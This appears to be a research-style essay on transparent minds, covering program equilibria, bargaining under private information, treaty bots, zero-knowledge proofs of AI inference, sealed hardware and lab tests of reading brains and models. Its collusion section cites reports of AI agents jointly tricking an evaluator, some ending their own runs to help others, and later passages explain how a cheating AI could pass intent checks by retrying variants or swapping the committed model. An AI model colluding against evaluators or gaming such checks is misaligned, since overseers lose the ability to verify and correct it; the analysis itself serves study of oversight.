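Modest skill at reading people is enough to make conditional cooperation worthwhile when conditional cooperators are common, but not when they are rare. Let *p* be the chance that two conditional cooperators recognize each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a defector fools one into cooperating. Otherwise, everyone defects. If a share *r* of the population are conditional cooperators and the rest are defectors, then with prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 a conditional cooperator earns 1 + 2*pr* − *q*(1 − *r*) on average, and a defector earns 1 + 4*qr*. Conditional cooperators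 earn more when *p*/*q* is greater than (1 + 3*r*)/(2*r*). If half the population are conditional cooperators, they must recognize each other more than 2.5 times as often as defectors fool them. If only a tenth are, they must do so more than 6.5 times as often.

In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can tell from a conversation who will cooperate. Participants talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would play a Prisoner's Dilemma afterwards, and predicted what the others would do. Their predictions were more accurate than chance, even though anyone planning to defect had a reason to hide it. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) repeated the main features of the experiment in three new studies, reanalysed the data from all known replications and confirmed the result.

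But beating chance is a much weaker result than a ratio of 2.5. Defectors also gain from learning to look sincere, so deceivers and sceptics might enter an arms race that, in the long run, leaves much cooperation and some exploitation. Reading a digital mind's file would presumably help the sceptics, unless minds also learned to disguise their files.

### Threats and unfair bargains

Readable minds can make believable threats as well as believable promises. Suppose the contractor threatens to delete the half-built payroll system unless the client adds 30% to the fee. Carrying out the threat would lose the contractor its own fee, so a client who couldn't inspect it might assume it was bluffing and refuse. If she can inspect it and finds that it really will delete the system, paying may be her best choice.

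She can protect herself by having a mind that visibly refuses all such demands, if the contractor reads it before making the threat. She can also refuse to read the contractor's mind. A threat that depends on her reading it won't work if she never does and the contractor knows this. A right not to read other minds could therefore be useful even to a person with nothing to hide.

Programs that read each other can also reach very unequal outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that they can sustain any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce by choosing their actions independently, provided each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that guarantee is 1 point. Suppose the contractor's program defects 60% of the time if the client's program cooperates with it, and always defects otherwise. The client gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 by cooperating and 1 by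 defecting, so she does better to cooperate. The contractor gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2. If the client's program cooperates with this program and defects against any other, the contractor can't gain by demanding more, so the unequal bargain is a program equilibrium. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, and mutual defection are also program equilibria.

Tennenholtz's theorem does not determine which of these equilibria the players will reach. Duclaux and colleagues' evolving populations all cooperated fully at high transparency, but none of the eight programs could demand an unequal share in this way. If both players submit the greedy program, each program detects that the other will not reliably cooperate, and both players get 1. A player might try to avoid this by committing first and leaving the other to adapt, but both players can try that.

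Bostrom and Shulman hope that AI could discourage "hardball" tactics that leave everyone worse off. They say AI seems especially helpful for enforcing agreements, but that it is less clear how much it would help people reach them. This seems right even for players who know everything about each other's programs. When each side also hides the worst price it would accept, bargaining can fail for that reason too.

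### Cooperation against a third party

In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects in separate cells can each inform on the other. They "cooperate" by staying silent, which is good for them, but if they are guilty, everyone else may prefer that they defect.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their paper with collusion in mind. Some proposals for keeping AI systems safe have one system check or argue against another, and these fail if the two collude. In their experiments, cooperation represents collusion, and it rises with transparency. They also point to reports on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents of 2026, which describe AI agents working together to trick an evaluator, with some ending their own runs to get information for others. These reports are evidence that AI agents can collude even to their own disadvantage, but they don't show whether reading each other's programs makes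 collusion more likely.

The payroll client might hire a second contractor to audit the first one's work. If the contractors can read each other, the auditor can verify that the builder will share the savings from a shoddy job, and the builder can verify that the auditor will say nothing. The client would do better if she could read both of them and they couldn't read each other. So it matters who can inspect whom, as well as how much inspection there is.

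Bostrom and Shulman describe the same problem on a larger scale. Firms that can make binding commitments to each other could form cartels and resist government regulation, and terrorists and price-fixers would find it easier to conspire. Better coordination at the state level could suppress such groups, but it could also help despots stay in power.

### Treaty bots

Bostrom and Shulman also imagine "treaty bots", AI systems that rivals would set up to enforce their agreements. Two states might, for example, agree to renounce war and hand enforcement to exact copies of a mind committed to that agreement. A treaty bot could also enforce terms that depend on judgement and are hard to write into a legal contract, such as a duty to make an honest effort. For many purposes it would need at least human-level general intelligence. The rivals would have to be sure that it served the treaty and not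 one of them.

They could build the bot together, in a form both can understand. But one side might hide a Trojan horse in it, a subtle flaw or piece of code that makes the bot favour that side when it matters. Joint construction fails if either side cannot find what the other has hidden.

Another way is for the less capable side to design the bot and the more capable side to inspect and accept it. It is much harder for the weaker side to hide something from a stronger inspector than the reverse. This fails if the weaker side cannot design a bot good enough for the job. It could also fail in a way Bostrom and Shulman do not mention. The stronger side might find an accidental flaw that it could exploit later and accept the bot without disclosing it, so its approval would show only that the bot was safe for the stronger side.

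Both methods may fail when one state is much less skilled than the other, since a state that can't find its rival's Trojan horses probably can't design a capable treaty bot either. Treaty bots are therefore most promising between rivals of roughly equal skill. Bostrom and Shulman think it might be easier for a state to build enforcement bots for its own internal use, because it could trust the people developing them.

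## Economic theory of trade without private information

A client and a contractor can fail to make a deal even if they trust each other completely. The client knows the most she would pay for a new payroll system, and the contractor knows the least it would accept. Either might get a better price by misstating their own number. Economists have worked out how much trade this prevents, which gives a rough idea of what two minds would gain if each could verify the other's number.

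### The cost of secret limits

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when one seller bargains with one buyer over an object, no rules can guarantee that it is sold exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The theorem assumes that each party knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range of the other's possible values and how likely each is. It also assumes that the two ranges overlap, that either party can walk away, and that no outsider puts in money.

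The theorem covers every trading procedure, including haggling and sealed bids. Any procedure has an equivalent in which both parties confidentially report their values to a coordinator, who then acts for them as they would have acted themselves. So it is enough to study procedures in which reporting honestly is in each party's interest.

In the standard case, the contractor's cost and the client's value are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100,000. The value exceeds the cost half the time, by about $33,300 on average, so if every worthwhile trade happened, the expected gain would be about $16,700 per pair, or 1/6 of the range.

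But getting both sides to be honest costs more than the trades create. If the system changes hands whenever the client's value *v* exceeds the cost, her chance of getting it is *v*. Her expected gain has to rise with her value at a rate equal to that chance, or she would do better to claim a lower value. Adding up these increases from a value of 0 gives her an expected gain of at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 across all clients. Contractors need another 1/6 on average to be honest about their costs. The total is 1/3, twice what the trades create, so an outsider would have to pay the missing 1/6.

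Without a subsidy, the best possible rules produce a sale only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. That happens 9/32 of the time, for an expected gain of 9/64. A simple game can achieve this, in which both sides name a price at the same time and, if the client's is higher, trade halfway between the two. In equilibrium, she offers two thirds of her value plus 1/12, and the contractor asks for two thirds of its cost plus 1/4. If the system is worth $60,000 to her and would cost $40,000 to build, she offers $48,333 and the contractor asks for $51,667. They don't trade, though a price of $50,000 would have left each of them $10,000 better off.

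Secrecy therefore prevents 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gains, because the trades that fail are the least valuable. The theorem also depends on values being spread over a continuous range. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Competition among many buyers and sellers shrinks the loss, so the theorem matters most for one-off deals between two parties. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) applies it to negotiations over several assets at once, such as patent portfolios.

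### Who gains from verified values

If an inspector verifies the client's value and the contractor's cost, neither has to be paid to be honest. They can trade whenever the value exceeds the cost, at a price halfway between the two. The table compares this with other arrangements in the standard case.

| Arrangement | Pairs that trade | Client's average gain | Contractor's average gain | Broker's average gain |
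|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rules without inspection | 28% | $7,031 | $7,031 | none |
| Both values verified, price halfway | 50% | $8,333 | $8,333 | none |
| Only the contractor can read the other side, and it names the price | 50% | $0 | $16,667 | none |
| Only the client can read the other side, and she names the price | 50% | $16,667 | $0 | none |
| Broker controls all trade but cannot read anyone | 12.5% | $2,083 | $2,083 | $4,167 |
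| Broker controls all trade and reads both sides | 50% | $0 | $0 | $16,667 |

Mutual verification is better for both sides on average, but not for everyone. A client whose value is above about $85,000 expects to gain more by hiding it, because she rarely misses a deal and often pays much less than the halfway price. However, refusing inspection might itself reveal that her value is high.

One-sided inspection also produces every worthwhile trade. But a contractor that can see a client would pay up to $60,000, and can make a final offer, will ask for $59,999. Economists call this surplus extraction. If the client makes the final offer instead, the contractor gains nothing from knowing her limit. When the contractor makes it, total gains rise by about 19% compared with the best rules without inspection. Judged by total wealth alone, this is an improvement, even though the client loses almost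 everything she used to gain from trading.

The broker in the table matters because a company might one day sell inspections to both sides. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that a profit-seeking broker who relies on honest reports would allow a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2, and that both traders would do better bargaining directly. If the broker could read both minds, it would allow every worthwhile trade and keep all the gains.

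Sealed hardware might compare the two numbers and output only a price. Even then, a client who knew the price was halfway between them could work out the contractor's cost and use it in their next negotiation.

### Investments that others can see

Suppose the client could spend $10,000 cleaning up her staff records, which would make the new system worth $16,000 more to her. The spending is worthwhile, since it would leave the two of them $6,000 better off in total. But if the contractor sees her higher value when they negotiate and takes half of the increase, she gains only $8,000 from spending $10,000. So she leaves the records as they are. This is the hold-up problem. She could avoid it by agreeing the price before she spent the money, but that is hard if nobody can yet specify the system.

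Hiding her value helps her less than one might expect. Suppose the system is worth $24,000 to her with the old records and $40,000 with clean ones, and the contractor, whose costs we can ignore, makes one final offer. If the contractor can read her value, it charges exactly that amount, so she would gain nothing from cleaning the records and leaves them as they are. The contractor makes $24,000 and she breaks even.

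Now suppose the contractor can see neither the client's value nor whether she cleaned the records. If she always cleaned them, it would always charge $40,000 and she would lose her $10,000. If she never did, it would charge $24,000 and she would do better to clean them. *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments* (Krähmer, 2024) works through an example of this kind of game. With the numbers here, in equilibrium the client cleans the records 60% of the time and the contractor asks for $40,000 37.5% of the time. Her average gain is still zero, and the contractor's is still $24,000. The extra value from cleaning is lost to cleaning costs and to deals that fail because the contractor asked for too much.

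Gul's *Unobservable investment and the hold-up problem* (2001) found that this changes if the seller can quickly make another offer after a refusal. As the time between offers shrinks, the buyer's investment approaches the efficient level. The seller still takes all the surplus, which is now $30,000 in this example, so the contractor earns $6,000 more than it would if it could read her mind.

Krähmer also considers investments that become more expensive the further they go. Suppose the client can choose any probability that the clean-up succeeds, and each extra percentage point costs $100 at first and $160 by the time she reaches 50%. She stops at 50%. The contractor charges $24,000, because a price of $40,000 would have only an even chance of being accepted and so would bring in $20,000 on average. The client keeps an average of $1,500. The contractor doesn't gain from reading her value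 in any of these cases, so it might benefit from promising not to look, if she could trust the promise.

Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, found that hold-up need not lead to underinvestment if the parties are patient and can keep investing until they agree on terms. *Investing in a Relationship* studies a principal who invests before a repeated relationship with an agent. In this model, visible returns can make informal contracts work better than formal ones, and the principal then invests more, partly to strengthen the relationship. Whether visible returns are better than hidden ones depends on who has the bargaining power.

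### Foreknowledge and insurance

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that information can make everyone worse off if it arrives before they have insured each other. Suppose two emulated contractors each have $100,000 and know that one of them will have a breakdown next year that costs it $64,000, but not which one. They agree to share the loss, so each will end up with $68,000.

Suppose one of two contractors will break down this year, and neither knows which. If they agree to split the loss, each ends up with $68,000. But if an inspector runs copies of both through the year before they sign, everyone learns which one will break down. The sound one then has no reason to share, and the two end up with $100,000 and $36,000. For someone whose satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, an even chance of those two amounts is worth the same as a certain $64,000. Although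 the test destroys no property, each contractor would have paid up to $4,000 beforehand to prevent it.

The test can do harm only if it comes before they sign. If the test shows how to prevent the breakdown cheaply, they are better off with it than with the insurance. Banning shared inspections would not necessarily protect the agreement, because a contractor could secretly test itself and refuse to sign if it found that it was sound.

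### Negotiation without lies

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight when war harms both sides. They could instead divide whatever is at stake roughly in proportion to their chances of winning and avoid the losses of fighting. One of his answers is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Another is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise to keep a settlement.

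For example, suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Country B would win 60% of the time if its army is strong and 20% of the time if it is weak. Country A thinks there is a one in four chance that the army is strong. A strong B expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it would reject any offer below 50. A weak B expects 20 − 10 = 10, so it would accept 10. If A offers 50, it keeps 50 for certain. If it offers 10, it keeps 90 when B is weak and gets 40 − 10 = 30 from a war when B is strong, an average of 75. So A offers 10, and there is a one in four chance of war. A strong B can't prevent the war by announcing its strength, because a weak B would announce the same thing.

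*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case in which inspection fails to prevent war. B also has a weak point in one of two locations. A won't risk a sneak attack on a guess, since it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. But inspectors who come to assess the army will also learn where the weak point is. With the numbers above, a strong B that admits inspectors gets an offer of 50, no more than it expects from fighting, and then suffers the sneak attack as well. So it keeps the inspectors out and the war happens, even though B could have proved its strength.

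Their solution is conditional disclosure. Each side hands its decisions to a device, such as a program, that can read the other side's device before disclosing anything. B's device might reveal B's information only to a device that will offer 60 to a strong B and will not attack the weak point. Both sides would then be 10 better off than in a war. If A submits any other device, B's device discloses nothing and punishes A.

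DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it and kept their own information secret. This includes the fully efficient trades that Myerson and Satterthwaite showed to be impossible when people can only report their values. The conditions are demanding:

- Each device can read the others and runs exactly as written.
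- Disclosure is verifiable, so a player can stay silent but can't pass off a false fact as true.
- The players have a shared source of random numbers and agree on how likely each possible set of private facts is.
- Players can keep their information from anyone who deviates, since otherwise the deviator could use it to escape punishment.

In the basic version, the devices are also as fragile as Tennenholtz's copy program. A second version avoids this fragility by extending Oesterheld's simulating program, but a player may still gain a very small amount by deviating. Like Tennenholtz's theorem, this theorem allows very unfair outcomes. DiGiovanni and Clifton described it as an upper limit on what agents with extreme transparency could achieve, and wrote that systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities.

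It also matters that inspectors cannot verify B's strength without learning its weak point. If they could verify the army's strength and learn nothing else, B would lose nothing by admitting them, but it would gain only if A offered more than 50.

There is less evidence that private information causes real conflicts than the theory might suggest. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015), participants played a crisis bargaining game in the laboratory, with and without a commitment problem and with and without private information. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. Private information made no significant difference, but Quek tested it only in situations where power was about to shift. It might matter more between sides whose relative power is stable. The stakes were also far smaller than in a war. Historical cases cannot easily settle the question, because states always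 have private information and historians can't know all of it.

*Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013), a thesis that combines experiments with case studies, finds that all three mechanisms it tested for enforcing agreements reduced conflict, while the evidence on three ways of signalling intentions was mixed. If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, inspecting a rival's army will do less for peace than ensuring that its promises still bind it once it is stronger. Reading the rival's intentions today would not be enough, because a sincere state, like a sincere contractor, can change its mind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes a similar argument about the period before one state develops superintelligence, and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger.

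### Steering people with the truth

Inspection might stop people from lying but still let them choose which truths to reveal. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) studies a cautious player who doesn't trust the other player's reasoning and so picks the option with the best worst case. The other player knows this and can truthfully commit in advance to some of its own later moves.

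Their simplest example fits the payroll client. Suppose she can order either a repair or a rebuild. The contractor could do the repair adequately or thoroughly, worth 1 or 3 to her, and the rebuild badly or decently, worth 0 or 2. It prefers to do the repair thoroughly and the rebuild decently, but she doesn't know that. The worst case is 1 for the repair and 0 for the rebuild, so she orders the repair. She gets 3 and the contractor gets 2.

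The contractor would rather do the rebuild, which would earn it 3. So it proves to her that it will do the rebuild decently, and doesn't mention its plans for the repair. The worst case for the rebuild is now 2, so she orders the rebuild. She has learned something true and her worst case has improved, but she ends up with 2 instead of 3.

This doesn't always work. If the contractor's preferred way of rebuilding were the one worth 0 to her, proving it would not change her mind. In a larger example with 16 possible endings, the informed player can steer the cautious one to only 4 of them. But if each player makes *n* choices between two options, *n* disclosures are enough to reach any ending that disclosure can bring about. With ten choices each, that means at most ten disclosures in a game with more than a million endings.

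The result depends on the client considering only worst cases and inferring nothing from what the contractor leaves out. A more suspicious client would ask why the contractor had proved its plans for one job and not the other. She could refuse to choose until she had seen its plans for both, and would then order the repair.

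## Cryptographic proofs about one's own intentions

The conditional disclosure theorem assumes devices that can reveal only true facts. A real contractor would need to prove a fact about itself to a suspicious client without handing over its whole file. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have had a tool for this called a zero-knowledge proof, a protocol that convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

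Such a protocol must be complete, so an honest prover always convinces the verifier of a true statement. It must be sound, so a prover almost always fails to convince the verifier of a false one. It must also be zero-knowledge, so the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

### Proving knowledge of a secret number

Claus Schnorr published a protocol in 1989 that is small enough to work through by hand. The powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1 when divided by 23. The sequence then repeats, so adding 11 to an exponent does not change the remainder.

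The contractor picks a secret exponent, 7, and publishes the seventh number in the list, 13. With numbers this small, anyone can look up the secret. In practice the prime has hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a feasible way to get from the published number back to the exponent. The contractor proves that it knows the exponent as follows:

1. It picks a new random number from 0 to 10, say 4, and sends the client 2⁴ = 16.
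2. The client replies with a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. The contractor multiplies its secret by the challenge and adds its random number, which gives 3 × 7 + 4 = 25. It sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 3.
4. The client checks that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder after dividing by 23. Both leave 8, so she accepts.

The protocol is complete because 2^(4 + 3 × 7) equals 2⁴ × (2⁷)³. It is sound because an impostor can prepare for only one challenge. If he could answer both challenges 3 and 5 after sending 16, his answers would be 3 and 6. These differ by 3 and the challenges differ by 2, so twice the secret must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, and only 7 does. Anyone who can answer two challenges therefore has the secret, and an impostor passes one time in eleven, a chance that becomes negligible with full-size numbers.

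The client learns nothing because she could have written the whole exchange herself. She could choose the challenge 2 and the answer 5 first, and then calculate that the opening message must be 4. These numbers would pass the check, and she could find them without the secret. The live exchange convinces her only because the contractor had to send its opening message before it saw her challenge.

Unlike a person, a digital mind can be restored to an earlier state. If the client can restore the contractor to the moment after it sent 16, she can send the challenge 3, restore it again and send 5. The two answers give her the secret, even if she can't interpret any of the numbers in the contractor's file. Cryptographers know how to design protocols that resist this kind of rewinding, and a mind whose saved states are controlled by other people would need one.

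### Committing to a hidden state

A cryptographic commitment fixes a value without revealing it. The contractor can run its file and a long random number through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of digits, and publish the string. Nobody knows how to find a second file that gives the same string, so the contractor can't switch files later. The random number matters when the hidden value is easy to guess. If the contractor committed to its lowest price without the random number, the client could hash every whole-dollar price up to $100,000 and see which matched.

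Proofs about hidden data can be fast. Microsoft's *Vega* lets someone prove from a mobile driver's licence that they are over 21 without showing the licence. Making the proof takes 92 milliseconds on an ordinary device, and checking it takes 23. The phone also signs a new random number from the website, using a key that never leaves the phone's hardware, so a thief can't use a copied licence.

The age proof works because a government has already signed the date of birth. Nobody has signed the contractor's intentions, so it would have to prove the result of a computation instead. Suppose the contractor and the client agree on a program that examines a mind's file and returns either "plan to defect" or "no plan to defect". The contractor publishes a commitment to its file and runs the program in private. It then proves to the client, without revealing its file, that some file matches the commitment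 and makes the program return "no plan to defect".

*ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would use similar proofs to control what AI agents do. An operator commits to a secret set of rules, and an agent's action goes ahead only with a proof that a known program applied those rules to the action and returned "allow". The draft warns developers not to treat a valid verdict as evidence that the rules are good.

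Fatonie and colleagues keep the rules secret because a published fraud rule would help fraudsters evade it. The payroll client has the same problem. If her program is public, a dishonest contractor can adjust itself until it passes. If she hides it, the contractor can't be sure that the program checks for plans to defect rather than for the lowest price the contractor would accept. She could commit to a hidden program and let an auditor they both trust examine it.

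### What the proof leaves open

A proof stops the contractor from lying about the program's output, but it doesn't make the program more accurate. If the program misses 10% of cheats, 10% of cheats can truthfully prove that they passed. A cheat could also run the program in private on slightly different versions of itself until one passed. If each version had an independent 10% chance, 22 versions would give it a 90% chance of at least one pass. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) designs proofs for AI services on the assumption that a dishonest provider might make up to 2⁶⁴ attempts. That assumption is reasonable for cryptography, where the chance of success per attempt can be made extremely small, but no known test of intentions is remotely that accurate. The client should therefore make the contractor commit to its file before the contractor learns which test it will face.

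The statement being proved may also be too narrow. A contractor that has never thought about the payroll system has no plan to defect, but it does not intend to deliver either. In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) describe a buyer who sees proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel and thinks he is buying a forklift, but it turns out to be an elephant. To avoid this, buyers have to think of every relevant question, and each answer takes more computation. A contractor that refuses to answer a question may look guilty.

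The proof also doesn't show that the committed mind is the one that will do the work. Song's proofs show that a provider has a valid record of the computation, whichever machine produced it. This gap is harmless when someone is selling AI responses, because producing a valid record afterwards takes at least as much computation as doing the work honestly. But a contractor that plans to vanish with the deposit could easily do the extra computation. It could keep a loyal copy of itself, prove things about the copy, and let a different version deal with the client.

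She could demand proof that the committed mind produced each message and piece of code. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves in this way that a language model produced a whole reply, including where the reply stops. But the contractor could still act through channels she doesn't check, for example by selling her staff records to a rival.

Even then, the proof may cover a slightly different mind from the one doing the work. Solberg's method works on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In a standard test on one model, that version's first choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) differed from the original's about one time in seven. For the proof to apply to its actual work, the contractor would have to run as the whole-number version all the time.

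Song instead checks random samples of the ordinary model's computation and tolerates rounding errors. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. Reducing that share to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song also excludes models that strategically cut their own reasoning short, since they would still be running as committed.

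Finally, the contractor may change after the proof. Fatonie and colleagues' verdicts expire and can be used only once, and the client could similarly ask for a new proof every week. She could also ask for proof that the contractor's file has changed only in agreed ways. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops proofs of training for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, although its timings cover only some of the operations. But a mind can lose its commitment through legitimate learning, so she would still need to rerun the test on the new file.

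### What proofs over neural networks cost

The time these proofs take has dropped sharply. In January 2025, *TopLoc* (2025) estimated that proving a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days, and checking the proof another 18. Later that year, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presented a system that, according to Solberg, makes a proof for the small model GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters, and found that one proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check.

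Solberg's system proves 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor. This costs about 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The largest model in these papers is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. Solberg reports that Anthropic's FlashProve can prove Maverick at about 111 tokens per second, in windows of 1,024 tokens, while keeping the parameters secret. By default, each proof covers only the one token that follows a window. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a text as ordinary software takes to read it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports proofs for a 70-billion-parameter model, but they check only a sample of its layers, and the result comes from a single run with test settings.

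At Solberg's prices, an AI contractor of that size could prove how its copies behaved in 300 staged scenes of 4,096 tokens each for about $19, in just under eight hours on one processor. The client would learn the contractor's default rate without anyone needing a program that reads intentions. But Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's parameters. About 63 clients with 300 proofs each could therefore pool them and reconstruct the contractor.

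Proofs about an emulated person would be much harder. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, about 250 times the number of parameters in Llama 4 Maverick, and someone would first have to work out an exact whole-number version of the brain. Proofs about AI models will probably be practical long before proofs about emulated people.

### Bargaining inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is sealed hardware that runs a program without letting even the machine's owner see its data. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it is running, so outsiders can check that it is the one they agreed to. This takes much less computation than proving every step, and it comes close to Hanson's safe, in which two copies confer and report one word.

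Stephenson and colleagues use it to solve an old problem for inventors. An investor won't pay for an idea he hasn't seen, but once he has seen it he can use it without paying. So the inventor keeps quiet and develops the idea alone. In their model, an invention is worth *ω* with the investor's help and a fraction *α*₀ of that without it, so an inventor who reveals nothing gets *α*₀*ω* and the investor gets nothing.

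Suppose the inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into sealed hardware. The inventor's agent explains the whole invention, and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If not, it deletes everything. In the model, the inventor gets what she could have earned alone plus half the gain from the deal, a share of (1 + *α*₀)/2. For an invention worth $1 million with backing and $400,000 without, the investor pays $700,000 and keeps $300,000 of value. Both do better than they would without the hardware.

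The agents may make mistakes, but an investor can protect himself by giving his agent a budget. In one of Stephenson and colleagues' examples, the inventor's share is 60% and the agent makes random errors in either direction. Without a budget, the investor starts to lose money when errors can reach 40% of the value of the best possible invention, but with one he can tolerate errors of up to 60%.

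Attackers sometimes break into the hardware too, as Stephenson and colleagues accept. They propose splitting the secret among machines from several providers, so that at least *k* providers must collude to steal it. The colluders share the secret's value, *ω*, if they aren't caught, and each loses *C* if they are. If the chance of detection is *p*, stealing isn't profitable as long as (1 − *p*)*ω*/*k* is no more than *pC*. The hardware can therefore protect a secret worth up to *kpC*/(1 − *p*).

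They work out an example with five providers, any three of which could reconstruct the secret. A single breach has a 0.5% chance of being detected. They assume that larger conspiracies are easier to detect, which gives three colluders a 4.4% chance of being caught. They value each provider's stake in the business at $7.5 billion, so the limit is about $1 billion. An inventor with a more valuable secret would reveal only part of it. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result is sensitive to them. If collusion made the breaches no easier to detect, the limit would fall to about $340 million.

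One payroll contractor's secrets are worth far less than the $1 billion limit. But if each contractor's secrets were worth $10,000 and one breach exposed every contractor on the service, the service would reach the limit at about 100,000 contractors.

Both sides have to trust the chip maker. Song points out that they rely on the maker's secret keys, the software built into the chip, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. They also have to trust their own agents to recognize when it is safe to talk.

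The agents may not be good at this. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models play the inventor's agent and answer an investor's question about an invention. They ran each model five times on every combination of ten inventions and four scenarios, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the invention it revealed.

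| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| Told it was not in sealed hardware | 0.303 |
| Told it was in sealed hardware | 0.445 |
| Told it was, and an attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| Told it was, and an attestation check failed | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim of security raised average disclosure about six times as much as adding a passing check to that claim did. The effect of the passing check varied widely across models. Seven revealed more and three revealed less, with Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rising by 0.40 and GPT-4o's falling by 0.53. All ten models revealed less when the check failed. In theory, the agent should reveal everything in a secure environment, but average disclosure stayed below half.

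None of the models ran in sealed hardware, and the checks were simulated. The study also assumes that an agent reveals more because it feels safer, though an agent might hold back because it thinks that will get it a good price. Still, a language model can judge its surroundings only from the text it receives, and a dishonest host could write that text. It would probably be safer for ordinary software to start the agent only after verifying the attestation.

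### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman worry that someone could secretly create, imprison, copy or abuse digital minds inside a private computer. They think society will need to monitor any hardware that could house such minds. To protect people's privacy, they suggest using a digital inspector with full access to the computer. It would report whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memory of the visit. Its source code might be open so that everyone could check how it works. Bostrom and Shulman add that cryptography might still make some things easier to hide.

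Letting an inspector into the computer requires more trust from the owner than a zero-knowledge proof does, because the inspector sees everything. The owner has to trust that the inspector is the published one, that its only output is the answer, and that no second copy keeps a record of what it saw. Sealed hardware could help with all of these, but this requires trusting the chip maker. The authorities have to trust that the owner has shown the inspector the whole computer and hasn't hidden a disk.

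Open code is less reassuring if the inspector is a trained neural network. Anyone could download its billions of parameters, but nobody could rule out a hidden flaw, like the Trojan horses in treaty bots, by reading them. People could measure its error rate on staged computers, but criminals could run the same tests until they found a crime it missed.

The owner also has to trust whoever decides what to ask. One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but the answers to 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility among a million. If the law made it a crime to plan a protest, the inspector would report people planning one, even if it deleted everything else it saw.

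Forgetting also makes an inspector's mistakes harder to correct. If only one computer in 1,000 hosted a crime, an inspector that correctly judged 99% of guilty owners and 99% of innocent ones would flag about ten innocent owners for every guilty one. Because it couldn't explain its decisions, the police would have to search every flagged computer themselves and see what the inspection was supposed to keep private.

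They could first send in a second inspector. If its errors were unrelated to the first one's, the owners both flagged would include about ten guilty people for every innocent one. But two inspectors that learned from similar examples would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second would have to be a very different kind of mind.

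## Laboratory tests of reading brains and AI models

A cryptographic proof or an inspector that forgets can be only as accurate as the underlying test of the mind. No emulated people exist to test, but researchers have measured how well they can read living brains and language models, the AI systems that generate text. They can mostly read words, and only a few experiments have tried to read intentions.

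### A choice between adding and subtracting

Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, scanned eight people with functional MRI, which measures brain activity through changes in the blood supply. Each person privately decided whether to add or subtract two numbers they had not yet seen, and held the decision in mind for between 3 and 11 seconds. The numbers then appeared, followed by four possible answers in random positions. The person pressed a button to pick an answer, which showed which operation they had chosen. They could not know in advance which button they would need, so the brain activity during the wait could not have been preparation for a particular finger movement.

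The researchers trained a program on seven of each person's eight scanning runs to distinguish brain activity before an addition from brain activity before a subtraction, then tested it on the eighth. It did best with activity from the middle of the front of the brain, where it was right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The program's 71% accuracy is for classifying patterns that each combined all the additions, or all the subtractions, from a run of 32 decisions, not for single decisions. It is also the best result from the many places in the brain that the researchers searched. The Max Planck Society's *Revealing secret intentions in the brain* (2007) announced an accuracy of 70% to the public without mentioning either point.

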